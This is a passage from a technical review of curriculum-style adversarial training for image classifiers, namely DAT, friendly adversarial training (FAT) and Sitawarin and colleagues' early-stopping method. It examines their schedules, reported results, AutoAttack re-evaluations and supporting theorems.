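Step 3 of the published pseudocode contradicts itself. Its formula continues the attack when FOSC is at or below the threshold and stops it when FOSC is above, which would stop attacks before they reach the required convergence. The comment next to the formula and the paper's main text both give the opposite rule, which is the one listed here and the only one that fits the method's purpose.

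Every image receives at least one PGD step because the first check comes after the first step. From epoch 100 onwards, the threshold is zero, and an image can score zero only if further PGD steps would not move it. DAT is then the same as plain adversarial training with a ten-step attack, so any benefit of DAT must come from the first 100 epochs.

The threshold also controls strength less closely than one would expect from the schedule. A single step can take an image's score far below the threshold, and ten steps may not be enough to reach it. In plain training with the same attack, fewer than 30% of the examples late in training scored below 0.1 after all ten steps. If DAT's examples behave similarly, the stopping rule affects only a minority of them after epoch 80, when the threshold reaches 0.1.

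DAT fits the general formula for curriculum methods that Sitawarin and colleagues could not apply to CAT. The difficulty of a perturbed image is the negative of its FOSC, and the permitted difficulty rises from −0.5 to 0 during training.

Zhang and colleagues objected that DAT, like CAT, needs domain knowledge to tune its schedule. The objection applies more strongly to DAT, because its schedule is fixed in advance, whereas CAT advances when validation accuracy stalls. Sitawarin and colleagues had this difficulty when they used DAT as a baseline. On CIFAR-10 with the usual budget, they followed the original schedule and lowered the threshold to zero over 80 of 100 epochs, but on other datasets robust accuracy improved when the threshold reached zero sooner. They chose 30 of 70 epochs for MNIST and 40 of 100 for Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

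### The experiments behind the schedule

Wang and colleagues first checked that FOSC tracks the strength of an attack. They trained an 8-layer network on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD, attacked the test images in the same way, and sorted the attacked images into 20 groups by FOSC value, from 0 to 0.1. Accuracy fell and loss rose roughly linearly as FOSC decreased. They also followed 20 images through the attack. FOSC fell towards zero on all of them, while the loss levelled off at very different values. A single loss threshold would therefore be too high for some images and too low for others, which is a good reason to prefer FOSC as a stopping rule.

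The first result also shows that tiny gradients were not the main cause of low scores on these images. Otherwise, the groups with the lowest FOSC would have contained mostly confident, correct answers. But a network trained this way labels only about 66% of clean test images correctly, so it is probably rarely confident about them. DAT applies the score to training images, where the same kind of network reached 87% accuracy in the 2020 experiment, and Wang and colleagues did not repeat the check on those images.

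Wang and colleagues' case for weak early attacks starts with how FOSC changes during plain adversarial training. The scores were much lower at epoch 10 than at epochs 60 and 100. They concluded that PGD easily finds well-converged examples at first and that the network overfits to them. Another possibility is that a barely trained network has small gradients, which would lower FOSC even if the attacks were no closer to convergence. Dividing each score by the gradient size would help separate these explanations, but Wang and colleagues report only the raw scores.

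A more direct test replaced PGD with FGSM for the first 20 epochs, then used PGD as usual. The final network was more robust than one trained with PGD throughout, and the share of late training examples with FOSC below 0.1 rose from under 30% to over 35%. This is better evidence than the FOSC measurements because it changes the early attack and measures the effect on accuracy, without relying on FOSC to define strength. Gupta and colleagues similarly found that ordinary training can replace the initial phase of adversarial training.

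It is unclear how much weaker FGSM was than PGD in those 20 epochs. FGSM moves every colour value by the full budget in one step, so it is weaker than PGD only where the gradient changes direction inside the box. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018) found that adversarial training makes the loss around each image nearly linear, and that simple attacks are then about as effective as complex ones. If this already holds early in training, the two attacks would have produced similar examples, and the improvement would need another explanation. The test also used only the small network and PGD attacks.

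### The reported gains

The table gives DAT's accuracy in per cent and, in brackets, the difference from plain adversarial training in percentage points. The attacks are the ones Wang and colleagues used to test CAT.

| Dataset and network | Clean | FGSM | PGD-20 | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4-layer | 97.96 (+0.35) | 95.34 (+0.63) | 91.27 (+0.65) | 91.47 (+0.44) |
| CIFAR-10, 8-layer | 72.17 (+5.86) | 52.81 (+4.16) | 42.40 (+2.38) | 37.26 (+0.93) |
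| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 85.03 (−2.27) | 63.53 (+7.43) | 48.70 (+2.90) | 47.27 (+0.47) |

On the 8-layer CIFAR-10 network, DAT improves both clean and robust accuracy. Most of the clean gain doesn't depend on FOSC, since the step-count curriculum reached 72.40% on the same network. FOSC appears to add 2.3 points under PGD-20 and 1.5 under the Carlini–Wagner attack.

On the WideResNet, clean accuracy falls by more than two points, while PGD-20 accuracy rises by almost three. Raising β in TRADES can also trade clean accuracy for robustness. The WideResNet results, which matter more in practice, therefore don't support the hope that weaker early attacks recover clean accuracy.

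The gains on CIFAR-10 also shrink as the test attack gets stronger. On the WideResNet, DAT leads by 7.4 points under FGSM, 2.9 under PGD-20 and 0.5 under the Carlini–Wagner attack, so the lead could disappear under a better attack.

Even the PGD-20 lead is hard to interpret, because the WideResNet baseline comes from Mądry and colleagues. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* notes that Rice and colleagues (2020) reported much higher robustness for plain PGD training than Mądry and colleagues had, even without early stopping. It also found that influential papers differed in details such as weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights small. Such details could account for a three-point difference.

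Wang and colleagues also present transferred attacks as evidence that weak early training improves robustness. Under the transferred 20-step attack that had barely affected the curriculum-trained network, the 8-layer network reached 72.02% accuracy with DAT and 65.60% with plain training. Both figures are almost identical to the networks' clean accuracies, so the comparison mostly measures clean accuracy.

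They also varied the perturbation budget used in training, and the gain from a weak start tended to shrink as the budget fell to 2/255. They expected this, because in a smaller box the loss has fewer peaks and the attacker's search is easier.

### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Wang and colleagues accompany the method with a theorem about the whole min-max problem. Let L_S(θ) be the average worst-case loss over the training set, with the true inner maximum for every image. The theorem bounds the size of its gradient with respect to the weights, which is zero when small changes to the weights no longer help. It rests on three assumptions:

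- The gradients of the loss change smoothly with the weights and with the input. The constant L_θx limits how fast the gradient for the weights can change as the image changes.
- Within each image's box, the loss is μ-strongly concave in the input. It forms a single dome that curves downwards at a rate of at least μ in every direction.
- The variance caused by training on random batches is at most σ².

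If every training example has a FOSC of at most δ, then after T updates with a suitable learning rate,

$$G \;\le\; 4\sigma\sqrt{L\Delta/T} \;+\; 2\delta L_{\theta x}^2/\mu$$

Here G is the expected squared size of the gradient, averaged over the T updates. Δ is the gap between the initial worst-case loss and its minimum, and L is a smoothness constant that combines the others. The first term shrinks as training continues. The second is an error floor that no amount of training removes. (This is the corrected version. Wang and colleagues thank Jiaojiao Fan for finding a mistake in the original proof.)

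The floor comes from training on imperfect attacks. On a dome with curvature μ, a point with FOSC at most δ lies within √(δ/μ) of the peak, so the gradient that updates the weights is off by at most L_θx√(δ/μ). Apart from the factor of 2, the floor is the square of this bound, so it is proportional to δ.

Strong concavity is the least realistic of the assumptions. It allows only one peak per box, but Mądry and colleagues found many separate ones. A network of ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged) and max-pooling also divides the input space into regions, and in each region its class scores are linear functions of the pixels. The cross-entropy of linear scores curves upwards or is flat, so the loss can bend downwards only at the borders between regions, and no positive μ fits the whole box. The assumption helps little even as an approximation,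 because if adversarial training makes the loss nearly linear, as *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* reports, μ would have to be close to zero and the floor would be very large.

Wang and colleagues defend the assumption by citing Sinha and colleagues' work on distributionally robust optimization. In that work, the attacker's objective includes a penalty that grows with the square of the perturbation, and a large enough penalty makes the objective concave. But DAT's objective has no such penalty inside the box.

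The proof also uses strong concavity to show that a small change in the weights moves the worst-case image only slightly. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020) reported that an attack can find sharply different perturbations for neighbouring settings of the weights.

Even if all three assumptions held, the theorem would give no reason to start with weak attacks. The bound gets worse as δ grows, so the best choice is the smallest possible δ at every update, which means a full-strength attack throughout training. Repeating the proof with a separate δ for each update makes the floor proportional to their average. If every attack just met its threshold, that average would be about 0.21 under the CIFAR-10 schedule, and any schedule that tightened sooner would lower it. At most, the theorem shows that imprecise early attacks do limited damage. It concerns only the training loss,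 not accuracy on new images, clean or attacked.

### Later tests with stronger attacks

Two of DAT's designers, Xingjun Ma and James Bailey, later helped test it with stronger attacks. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) examines a way PGD can fail without the usual symptoms of gradient masking. An attacker can cause a mistake by raising the score of a wrong class or by lowering the score of the correct one, but these aims may require opposite changes to the same pixel. If lowering the correct score has the steeper gradient, PGD does that, even when only raising the wrong score would lead to a misclassification. The paper's margin decomposition attack first works on each aim separately and then combines them.

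They applied this attack and AutoAttack to 17 WideResNet models trained on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. The table shows the accuracy of four of them in per cent. PGD here takes 100 steps from each of five random starts.

| Training | Clean | PGD | Margin decomposition | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 87.25 | 45.32 | 44.70 | 44.45 |
| DAT | 84.48 | 51.40 | 44.94 | 42.90 |
| Plain, stopped early | 85.52 | 55.80 | 52.94 | 52.34 |
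| TRADES | 84.92 | 54.98 | 52.74 | 52.54 |

(One of their tables lists DAT's clean accuracy as 84.36%, apparently because two rows exchanged values.)

DAT leads plain training by six points under PGD but trails it by 1.5 points under AutoAttack, and its clean accuracy is almost three points lower. PGD overstates DAT's robustness by 8.5 points and plain training's by less than one. The paper lists six models as most affected by imbalanced gradients, all of which lost more than two points when margin decomposition replaced the best earlier single attack. DAT lost 1.96 points, just short of that cut-off.

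The early-stopped and TRADES models both beat DAT on clean accuracy and lead it by more than nine points under AutoAttack. Several groups trained these models with different settings, so the training method alone may not explain the whole gap. Still, the comparison gives no evidence that DAT achieves a better combination of clean and robust accuracy than TRADES.

Sitawarin and colleagues compare the methods more evenly, because they trained every method themselves and kept the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy on validation data. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then AutoAttack accuracy, in per cent.

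| Dataset and network | Budget | Plain | DAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 8/255 | 80.67 / 45.19 | 81.83 / 42.97 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 8/255 | 86.18 / 49.72 | 86.72 / 45.38 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 8/255 | 51.76 / 21.93 | 54.65 / 20.85 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 8/255 | 60.77 / 24.54 | 54.71 / 20.35 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 16/255 | 63.66 / 23.78 | 57.28 / 18.94 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 24/255 | 41.68 / 15.21 | 31.21 / 14.36 |
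| Imagenette, ResNet-34 | 16/255 | 49.10 / 28.00 | 66.20 / 30.30 |
| Imagenette, ResNet-34 | 24/255 | 42.55 / 21.05 | 52.50 / 24.50 |
| MNIST, small network | 0.3 | 98.07 / 85.47 | 98.93 / 92.24 |
| MNIST, small network | 0.45 | 11.22 / 11.22 | 97.98 / 65.71 |

On CIFAR-10 with the usual budget, DAT gains at most about one point of clean accuracy and loses two to four points of robust accuracy. The original training schedule may be part of the reason. Sitawarin and colleagues first cut the learning rate at epoch 40, when DAT's threshold was still 0.25. If robust overfitting sets in soon after that cut, the network's robust accuracy peaks before it has trained on full-strength attacks. But they shortened the schedule for CIFAR-10 with the two larger budgets, and DAT still did worse than plain training in both clean and robust accuracy.

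DAT does much better on MNIST and Imagenette. With the largest MNIST budget, plain adversarial training produced a network that gives the same output for every image. Mądry and colleagues had seen the same failure in their smallest networks. Sitawarin and colleagues tried other optimizers, learning rates and random seeds, but could not train a useful network with full-strength attacks at budgets of 0.35 or more. DAT reached 65.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 0.45. On Imagenette with a budget of 16/255, it raised clean accuracy by 17 points and robust accuracy by two.

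These results are the best evidence for DAT, and they suggest that starting with weaker attacks helps most when full-strength attacks keep the network from learning much. Plain training on Imagenette may have been close to that point, since it reached only 49% clean accuracy. Budget size can't fully explain the results, because DAT won on Imagenette but lost on CIFAR-10 at the same budgets of 16/255 and 24/255.

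## Stopping the attack at misclassification: friendly adversarial training

CAT and DAT weaken the attack early in training, then raise it to full strength. Friendly adversarial training (FAT) keeps the attack short throughout training for images that the network is easily made to misclassify. Zhang and colleagues (the FAT group, not the TRADES group) argue that a training example only needs to fool the network, and that pushing it far past the decision boundary makes it needlessly hard to learn from. FAT therefore stops attacking an image when the network misclassifies it, or a few steps later.

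### The friendly objective

Plain adversarial training looks for the allowed perturbation with the highest loss. FAT looks for a different point in the box 𝒳 of allowed images:

$$\tilde{x} = \arg\min_{x' \in \mathcal{X}} L(f(x'), y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L(f(x'), y) - \min_{c} L(f(x'), c) \ge \rho$$

Here y is the correct label and c runs over all the classes. The term with the minimum over c is the loss the network would have if its own prediction were the correct label. The difference on the left of the inequality is therefore zero when the network is right and positive when it is wrong. The constant ρ > 0 sets the minimum size of this difference. Among all perturbations that make the network misclassify the input by at least this margin, the formula selects the one with the lowest loss. Training then adjusts the weights to lower that loss, as usual, so both the inner and the outer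 problem are minimizations.

With the cross-entropy loss, the difference equals the raw score of the predicted class minus the raw score of the correct class. A margin of ρ = 0.1, for example, means that the network must give a wrong class about 1.1 times the probability of the correct one.

If no allowed perturbation can make the model misclassify an image by this margin, the formula has no solution. Zhang and colleagues then keep the old rule of maximizing the loss. They justify the combination with an upper bound on the robust error.

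### PGD-K-τ, line by line

FAT doesn't solve this problem directly. It runs ordinary PGD and cuts it short, using an algorithm called PGD-K-τ. K is the largest number of steps and τ is the number of extra steps the attack may take after it has succeeded:

1. Start from the original image.
2. If the attack has already taken K steps, return the current image.
3. Check the network's prediction. If it is wrong and τ is 0, return the current image.
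4. If it is wrong and τ is above 0, lower τ by 1.
5. Take one PGD step of size α that raises the loss, clip the result to the budget, and go back to line 2.

(In one printed version, the pseudocode treats the class with the lowest probability as the prediction. This is a slip, and the released code uses the highest.)

The extra steps usually come right after the first mistake. If one of them restores the correct answer, τ stays the same until the network is wrong again. When τ equals K, the attack never stops early, and FAT becomes plain adversarial training.

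Suppose there are two classes and the attack takes at most ten steps, each a tenth of the budget. The correct class's score starts 0.7 above the wrong one's, and each step lowers this difference by 0.2. The difference is 0.1 after three steps and −0.1 after four, so the network misclassifies the input at the fourth step. The loss in the table is the logistic loss, log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the score difference. This is the two-class form of the cross-entropy.

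| Stopping rule | Steps taken | Score difference | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0.7 | 0.40 |
| τ = 0 | 4 | −0.1 | 0.74 |
| τ = 1 | 5 | −0.3 | 0.85 |
| Full PGD | 10 | −1.3 | 1.54 |

The choice of example also affects how much the weights change. The slope of the loss with respect to the score difference has magnitude 0.52 for the friendly example (at −0.1) and 0.79 for the full-strength one (at −1.3). Other things being equal, the full-strength example therefore changes the weights about one and a half times as much.

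### How far the algorithm departs from the objective

PGD-K-τ raises the loss at every step without searching for a misclassified point with low loss. It returns a point on a single path, while other misclassified points in the box may have a lower loss. Its steps also skip over the best point on the path. In the example, with ρ = 0.05, the optimal point under the friendly objective has a score difference of −0.05 and a loss of 0.72, but the attack jumps from 0.1 to −0.1.

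The algorithm doesn't enforce the margin either. Zhang and colleagues describe τ × α as an approximation to ρ, but τ × α is a distance in colour values and ρ is a difference in loss. The change in loss over a given distance depends on the gradient, which varies between images and changes during training. If each step in the example lowered the score difference by 0.6 instead of 0.2, the attack with τ = 0 would stop at −0.5, a larger margin than τ = 1 produces in the table. So τ sets the number of extra steps but not how confidently wrong the network is at the end.

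Zhang and colleagues also tried finding friendly examples without the projection back into the box. The only limit on the perturbation is then the number of steps multiplied by the step size. With ten steps and step sizes from 0.003 to 0.015, on colour values scaled from 0 to 1, this limit ranges from 0.03 to 0.15, compared with a usual budget of about 0.031.

### Which images get the weakest attack

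An image that the network misclassifies from the start gets exactly τ attack steps, as long as it stays misclassified. At τ = 0 it gets none, so in the printed algorithm the network trains on the unmodified image. The released code, *Friendly Adversarial Training*, instead shifts every image to a random point in the box before checking the prediction, so an image that gets no attack steps still has random noise of up to the full budget. The code for plain FAT also adds a little random noise at each step, according to its comments to escape local minima.

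If PGD cannot make the network misclassify an image, that image gets all K steps. FAT therefore attacks images more gently the closer they are to the decision boundary, or the further they are on the wrong side. DAT tends to do the opposite early in training, because its score can be low on images that the network classifies correctly and confidently.

Wang, Zou and colleagues found that replacing PGD with FGSM reduced robustness mainly when they did so on images that the network classified correctly. This supports FAT's choice to weaken the attack on misclassified images, but only in part, because FGSM still moves an image by the full budget, whereas FAT at τ = 0 may not attack it at all. FAT also weakens the attack on images that the network classifies correctly until an attack flips them, and these belong to the group for which a weaker attack reduced robustness in the experiment.

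### Why the attack gets longer by itself

An untrained network labels about one CIFAR-10 image in ten correctly. At τ = 0, FAT would therefore apply no attack steps to about nine images in ten in the first batches, so training begins much like ordinary training. As the network improves, fewer images start out misclassified, the attack needs more steps to cause misclassification in the rest, and more images stay correctly classified through all K steps. The average number of attack steps therefore rises without any change to the settings.

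Zhang and colleagues confirmed this by counting the backward passes per training image on three networks, with τ fixed at 0, 1, 2 or 3. The average rose gradually over 100 epochs, with slight jumps at epochs 60 and 90, when they divided the learning rate by ten. They took the jumps as a sign that the networks had become substantially more robust. But robust overfitting also makes training images harder to attack, often just after a cut in the learning rate, while robustness on test images falls. Because they counted passes on training images, the jumps could reflect either a real gain in robustness or overfitting.

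### How much computation FAT saves

FAT averaged well under ten attack steps per image, and fewer with a smaller τ. For the image in the worked example, a training step at τ = 0 takes five forward and backward passes instead of eleven, including the one that updates the weights.

FAT saves less computation as the network fits its training images better, because every image that withstands the attack takes all K steps. If the network resists the full attack on 60% of its training images, the average is at least six steps out of ten, so FAT saves at most 40% of the attack's computation.

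FAT probably saves less time than the pass counts suggest. The released code removes each finished image from the batch but continues until the last one stops, so most batches still need ten passes in sequence, on fewer and fewer images. A graphics processor handles many images at once, so shrinking an already small batch saves little time. The code also computes one extra gradient for each image in the round when it removes that image, and leaves that gradient out of its count. Sitawarin and colleagues' method stops PGD early in a similar way, and they describe their method as only slightly faster than plain adversarial training. But it returns to full attacks late in training, so FAT could save more.

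### What τ does to the two accuracies

Zhang and colleagues trained a small 8-layer network and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each value of τ from 0 to 10, five times each. The attack took at most ten steps of size 0.007. Clean accuracy fell significantly as τ rose. Robust accuracy rose at first and levelled off from about τ = 2 under FGSM, PGD with 10, 20 and 100 steps, and the Carlini–Wagner attack. They concluded that values from 0 to 3 are enough, although the best choice also depends on the step size and on K.

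Lowering τ from 10 to 2 appears to recover clean accuracy without losing robustness, but below 2, τ trades one for the other, as β does in TRADES. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* treats FAT and DAT as the same trick, stopping PGD early, with different rules for when to stop. It also found that stopping early can raise clean accuracy while accuracy under ten-step PGD stays comparable.

The experimental settings explain some of the plateau. Five steps of 0.007 are enough to go from the centre of the box to its edge, and nine are enough to cross it. Once an image is at the edge, further steps change little, so training with τ = 7 and with τ = 10 must be nearly the same. This can't be the whole explanation, because clean accuracy kept falling after robust accuracy had levelled off. The plateau also needs to be checked with AutoAttack, because every attack in this test follows gradients,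 and DAT's lead over plain training under such attacks disappeared under AutoAttack.

### The hand-set schedule

Zhang and colleagues present FAT as a curriculum that, unlike CAT and DAT, becomes harder automatically. That description fits FAT with a fixed τ, but for their main results they raised τ at epochs chosen in advance. The table shows the schedules in the released code, including those for versions of FAT built on TRADES and on a third method, MART.

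| Version | Epochs in total | Schedule for τ |
|---|---|---|
| FAT | 120 | 0 until epoch 50, 1 until 90, then 2 |
| FAT for TRADES | 85 | 0 until epoch 30, 1 until 50, 2 until 70, then 3 |
| FAT for MART | 90 | 0 until epoch 20, 1 until 40, 2 until 60, 3 until 80, then 4 |

The three schedules all differ, and each changes τ at preset epochs, regardless of the network's behaviour. A developer who applies FAT to a new dataset has to choose these epochs, just as a developer using DAT has to choose how its threshold changes. CAT is more automatic because it strengthens the attack when validation accuracy stalls. Zhang and colleagues list the choice of τ as a question for further research. But a bad schedule probably does less damage in FAT than in DAT, because the misclassification rule adapts the attack to each image whatever τ is.

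The schedule also makes it easy to train the wrong baseline when comparing FAT with plain adversarial training. For the baseline, the code's instructions set τ to 10 and the schedule option to "False", which is meant to switch the schedule off. But the code converts this text with a Python function that treats any non-empty text as true. The schedule therefore stays on and overrides τ, and the command trains a second FAT network instead of the baseline. This can't have affected the paper's main comparisons on WideResNets, since their baselines come from other groups' publications and released models.

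### Plugging the rule into TRADES

FAT changes only how training examples are found, so it can be combined with other training losses. FAT for TRADES runs the usual TRADES attack on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but stops it using the PGD-K-τ rule.

The paper prints two different losses for this method. The first, in an equation, is

$$\mathrm{CE}(f(x), y) + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(\tilde{x})\big)$$

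CE is the cross-entropy, KL is the divergence, x is the clean image and x̃ the attacked one. The second, in the pseudocode, is

$$\mathrm{CE}(f(\tilde{x}), y) + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(\tilde{x})\big)$$

The second version computes the cross-entropy on the attacked image. The original TRADES loss uses the clean image, and Yang, Kong and Kim (2023) state the loss the same way in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*. The released code also uses the clean image. The pseudocode is therefore almost certainly a misprint, and the published results come from the TRADES loss with a shorter attack. The difference matters to anyone who implements the method from the paper, because a network trained with the second version is never trained on a clean image with its correct label, except when the attack stops at once.

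The stopping rule fits TRADES less naturally than plain adversarial training, because the TRADES penalty doesn't depend on the correct label, while FAT uses that label to decide when to stop the attack. If the network misclassifies the clean image and τ is 0, the attack takes no steps. The network's outputs on the clean and attacked images are then almost identical, so the penalty is close to zero and the image gets ordinary training.

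With τ = 1, the attack on the same image moves the prediction away from the network's wrong answer and may move it to the correct one. If it does, the image is no longer misclassified, so the rule lets the attack continue, possibly for all K steps. Training would then penalize the network for giving a better answer on the attacked image than on the clean one. The cross-entropy on the clean image works against this. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often it happens.

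### Plugging the rule into MART

MART comes from the same 2020 paper by Wang, Zou and colleagues as the experiment on misclassified images. It gives those images extra weight in the loss:

$$\mathrm{BCE}(f(\tilde{x}), y) + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(\tilde{x})\big)\,\big(1 - p_y(x)\big)$$

Here p_y(x) is the probability that the network gives the correct class on the clean image. The last factor is close to 1 when the network is badly wrong and close to 0 when it is confidently right. BCE is a stricter cross-entropy, which adds a penalty on the most probable wrong class:

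$$\mathrm{BCE}(f(\tilde{x}), y) = -\log p_y(\tilde{x}) - \log\Big(1 - \max_{k \ne y} p_k(\tilde{x})\Big)$$

Yang and colleagues give the same formula for MART, and the released FAT code implements it apart from tiny constants that prevent numerical errors. Unlike in TRADES, the first term in MART applies to the attacked image. FAT for MART keeps this loss and finds the attacked image with PGD-K-τ on the ordinary cross-entropy.

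MART and FAT partly counteract each other. MART puts the most weight on the divergence for images that the network misclassifies, but FAT hardly attacks these images. For the first 20 epochs, when τ is 0, the clean and attacked versions of such an image differ only by slight noise, so the divergence is close to zero and adds little to the loss despite its large weight. The term gains some influence as τ rises to 4.

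### The independent method of Sitawarin and colleagues

In March 2020, shortly after Zhang and colleagues published FAT, Sitawarin and colleagues proposed a similar method called adversarial training with early stopping in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through Progressive Hardening*. In November 2021 they retitled the paper *SAT* and explained the method as a way to smooth the loss. Each group describes the other's work as independent or concurrent.

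Their main version, P-SAT, measures an image's difficulty as the probability of the most probable wrong class minus that of the correct class. This gap is close to −1 when the network is confidently right, 0 at the decision boundary and close to 1 when it is confidently wrong. Before each PGD step, the program stops attacking any image whose gap exceeds a limit λ, which rises from 0 to 1 during training.

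At λ = 0, the attack stops as soon as the network is wrong, which is FAT's rule with τ = 0. The two methods differ later in training. In the worked example, λ = 1/3 stops the attack after seven steps, when the score difference is −0.7 and the gap is 0.336. With λ = 2/3, the attack takes all ten steps because the gap is only 0.57 at the end. At λ = 1, no image can exceed the limit, so P-SAT is the same as plain adversarial training, while FAT allows only two extra steps even in its last epochs.

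Sitawarin and colleagues say that FAT's criterion is the number of PGD steps, whereas theirs is a concrete measure of difficulty. This undersells FAT, which decides when to stop the attack by waiting for a misclassification and only then counting steps. But they do identify an advantage of P-SAT, since λ controls how confidently wrong the network may be and FAT's τ does not. Zhang and colleagues give an alternative definition of a friendly example that uses the same probability gap, with ρ as its lower limit, but their algorithm doesn't measure the gap.

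For two classes, stopping early also has a firmer justification in P-SAT. The loss then depends only on the gap, so limiting the gap to λ is the same as limiting the loss to

$$\gamma = -\log\frac{1-\lambda}{2}$$

The attack now maximizes the smaller of the loss and γ. This is the ordinary attack unless some allowed perturbation raises the loss to γ. In that case, no other perturbation can score higher, so the attack can stop as soon as it finds one. Sitawarin and colleagues conclude that early stopping solves the limited problem exactly. However, PGD may miss such a perturbation in a deep network, and when it does find one, the loss usually ends slightly above γ. In the worked example with λ = 1/3, γ is 1.099 but the attack stops at a loss of 1.103. With more than two classes, the limit on the loss changes with the perturbation, and early stopping is only a heuristic.

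P-SAT still needs a schedule. On the small CIFAR networks, Sitawarin and colleagues raised λ by a third at epochs 40, 60 and 80 of 100. On WideResNets, they found that raising it at epochs 30, 40 and 50 worked better. They also used a gradual schedule that raised λ from 0 to 1 between epochs 30 and 70.

### The loss-smoothing rationale

Sitawarin and colleagues first argued that training on examples that are too hard at the start makes a network overfit to them or settle on a trivial solution, such as giving the same answer for every image. The 2021 version adds a reason based on *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, which had shown that the gradient of the adversarial loss can change more abruptly between nearby weights as the budget ε grows. An attack that stops early uses less of the budget, so it should act like a smaller ε and make the loss smoother. Sitawarin and colleagues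 expected this to speed up convergence and lead to weights that work better on new images. They also confirmed that the average perturbation grows during training under their method.

To test the idea, they also built a version called H-SAT that controls sharpness directly. For each image, it estimates the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which measures how sharply the loss curves as the weights change. At each PGD step, it attacks only the fraction λ of the batch with the smallest eigenvalues. H-SAT takes about 50% more computation than plain adversarial training. They acknowledge that it also has a conceptual flaw, because curvature is low for both very easy and very hard images, so a low value doesn't guarantee an easy example.

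After the first cut in the learning rate, P-SAT had the lowest curvature, followed by H-SAT and then plain training. This supports the claim that early stopping leads to smoother solutions, but the evidence that smoothness improves generalization is weak. The gap between training and test accuracy under attack was 2.42 ± 0.18 points for plain training, 2.33 ± 0.24 for P-SAT and 2.08 ± 0.21 for H-SAT. P-SAT had the lowest curvature but a larger gap than H-SAT, and its interval overlaps heavily with that of plain training, although Sitawarin and colleagues say that the order of the gaps matches the curvature.

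Their account implies that early stopping should matter more when the attack has a larger budget. With a small budget, few attacks get far enough past the boundary to trigger the rule, so P-SAT runs almost like plain adversarial training. With a larger budget, the rule stops more attacks, and Sitawarin and colleagues report that P-SAT's advantage tends to grow. The same reasoning applies to FAT, which has few attack steps to cut when the budget leaves little room beyond the boundary.

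## Two arguments for friendly examples: the risk bound and cross-over mixture

Zhang and colleagues give two reasons for training on friendly examples, which only just fool the network. The first is a theorem that bounds a classifier's robust error, the share of inputs that some allowed perturbation can make it misclassify. They say friendly examples tighten this bound. The second is that a full-strength attack pushes examples of one class in among those of another. They call this cross-over mixture and blame it for the loss of clean accuracy.

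### The bound on robust error

The theorem holds for any classifier f and any loss L that is never negative and is at least 1 on every wrong answer:

$$R_{\text{rob}}(f) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[L(f(x), y)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[L^*(x, y)\big]$$

The first term is the average loss on clean images. The second depends on whether any allowed perturbation makes the network misclassify the image. If one does, L* is the lowest loss among the misclassified points in the box, plus the small constant ρ from the friendly objective. If none does, L* is the highest loss in the box.

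The proof has three steps:

1. Split the robust error as TRADES does, into the share of inputs that the network gets wrong without any attack and the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary.
2. The first share is at most the average clean loss, because every wrong answer has a loss of at least 1.
3. The second share is at most the share of inputs that some allowed perturbation can make the network misclassify. L* is at least 1 for each of these inputs and never negative for the rest, so its average is at least as large as that share.

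Cross-entropy, the loss that FAT uses, doesn't quite meet the theorem's condition. If the network gives the correct class a probability just under one half and a wrong class just over, its answer is wrong but the loss is only about log 2, or 0.69. Dividing the loss by log 2 fixes this, because a wrong answer always leaves the correct class with a probability of at most one half, however many classes there are. The division doesn't change which weights minimize the loss.

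Step 3 proves more than the theorem states. The share of inputs that some perturbation can make the network misclassify is the robust error itself, so the second term is already a valid bound and the first is unnecessary. Using the second term alone also fits FAT, whose basic version has no separate loss on clean images. Including the first term weakens the claim that the bound is tight. The bound for plain adversarial training is the average of the highest loss in the box. An image that withstands every attack, with a clean loss of 0.1 and a highest loss of 0.4, adds 0.4 to that bound and 0.5 to the theorem's. The friendly bound is therefore reliably tighter only without the clean term.

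Zhang and colleagues name TRADES as an example of a looser bound, but they compare their own bound with the highest loss against the correct label. That loss comes from plain adversarial training, not TRADES, whose penalty doesn't use the label.

### From a tighter bound to a better classifier

Even without the clean term, the theorem supports FAT only if minimizing a tighter bound gives a more robust classifier. That doesn't follow. Suppose a developer can choose between two classifiers:

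| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Robust error | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Looser bound | 0.90 | 1.20 |
| Tighter bound | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Both bounds are valid, and the second is tighter for each classifier. But minimizing the second bound selects B, which is less robust than A, the classifier selected by minimizing the first. A bound should rank classifiers in the same order as their robust error, and tightness doesn't guarantee that unless the bound is exact.

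Theorists study the stricter question of whether minimizing a substitute loss also minimizes the error. In ordinary classification, common losses such as cross-entropy have this guarantee, but the adversarial case is less settled. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) reviews two papers that claimed no convex loss has it for linear models, and a third that challenged the claim. Zhang and colleagues don't prove such a guarantee for the friendly loss.

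The friendly bound also has a property that makes it a poor training objective. Take a two-class problem and an image that the network classifies correctly but that an allowed perturbation can flip. The network's scores change continuously across the box, so the box must contain points just past the decision boundary, where the loss is log 2. L* is therefore log 2 + ρ, and it keeps this value under small changes to the weights for as long as the attack can succeed. A method that followed the gradient of the bound would get no signal from the images that most need attention. (With more classes, the value can vary, because it also depends on the probabilities of the other classes.)

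FAT does get a training signal, because it finds an example, holds it fixed and lowers the loss there instead of following the gradient of the bound. In plain adversarial training, holding the example fixed gives the correct gradient of the worst-case loss, since the box the attack searches doesn't depend on the weights. But the set of misclassified points changes with the weights, so the theorem doesn't describe what FAT minimizes, and friendly examples need another justification.

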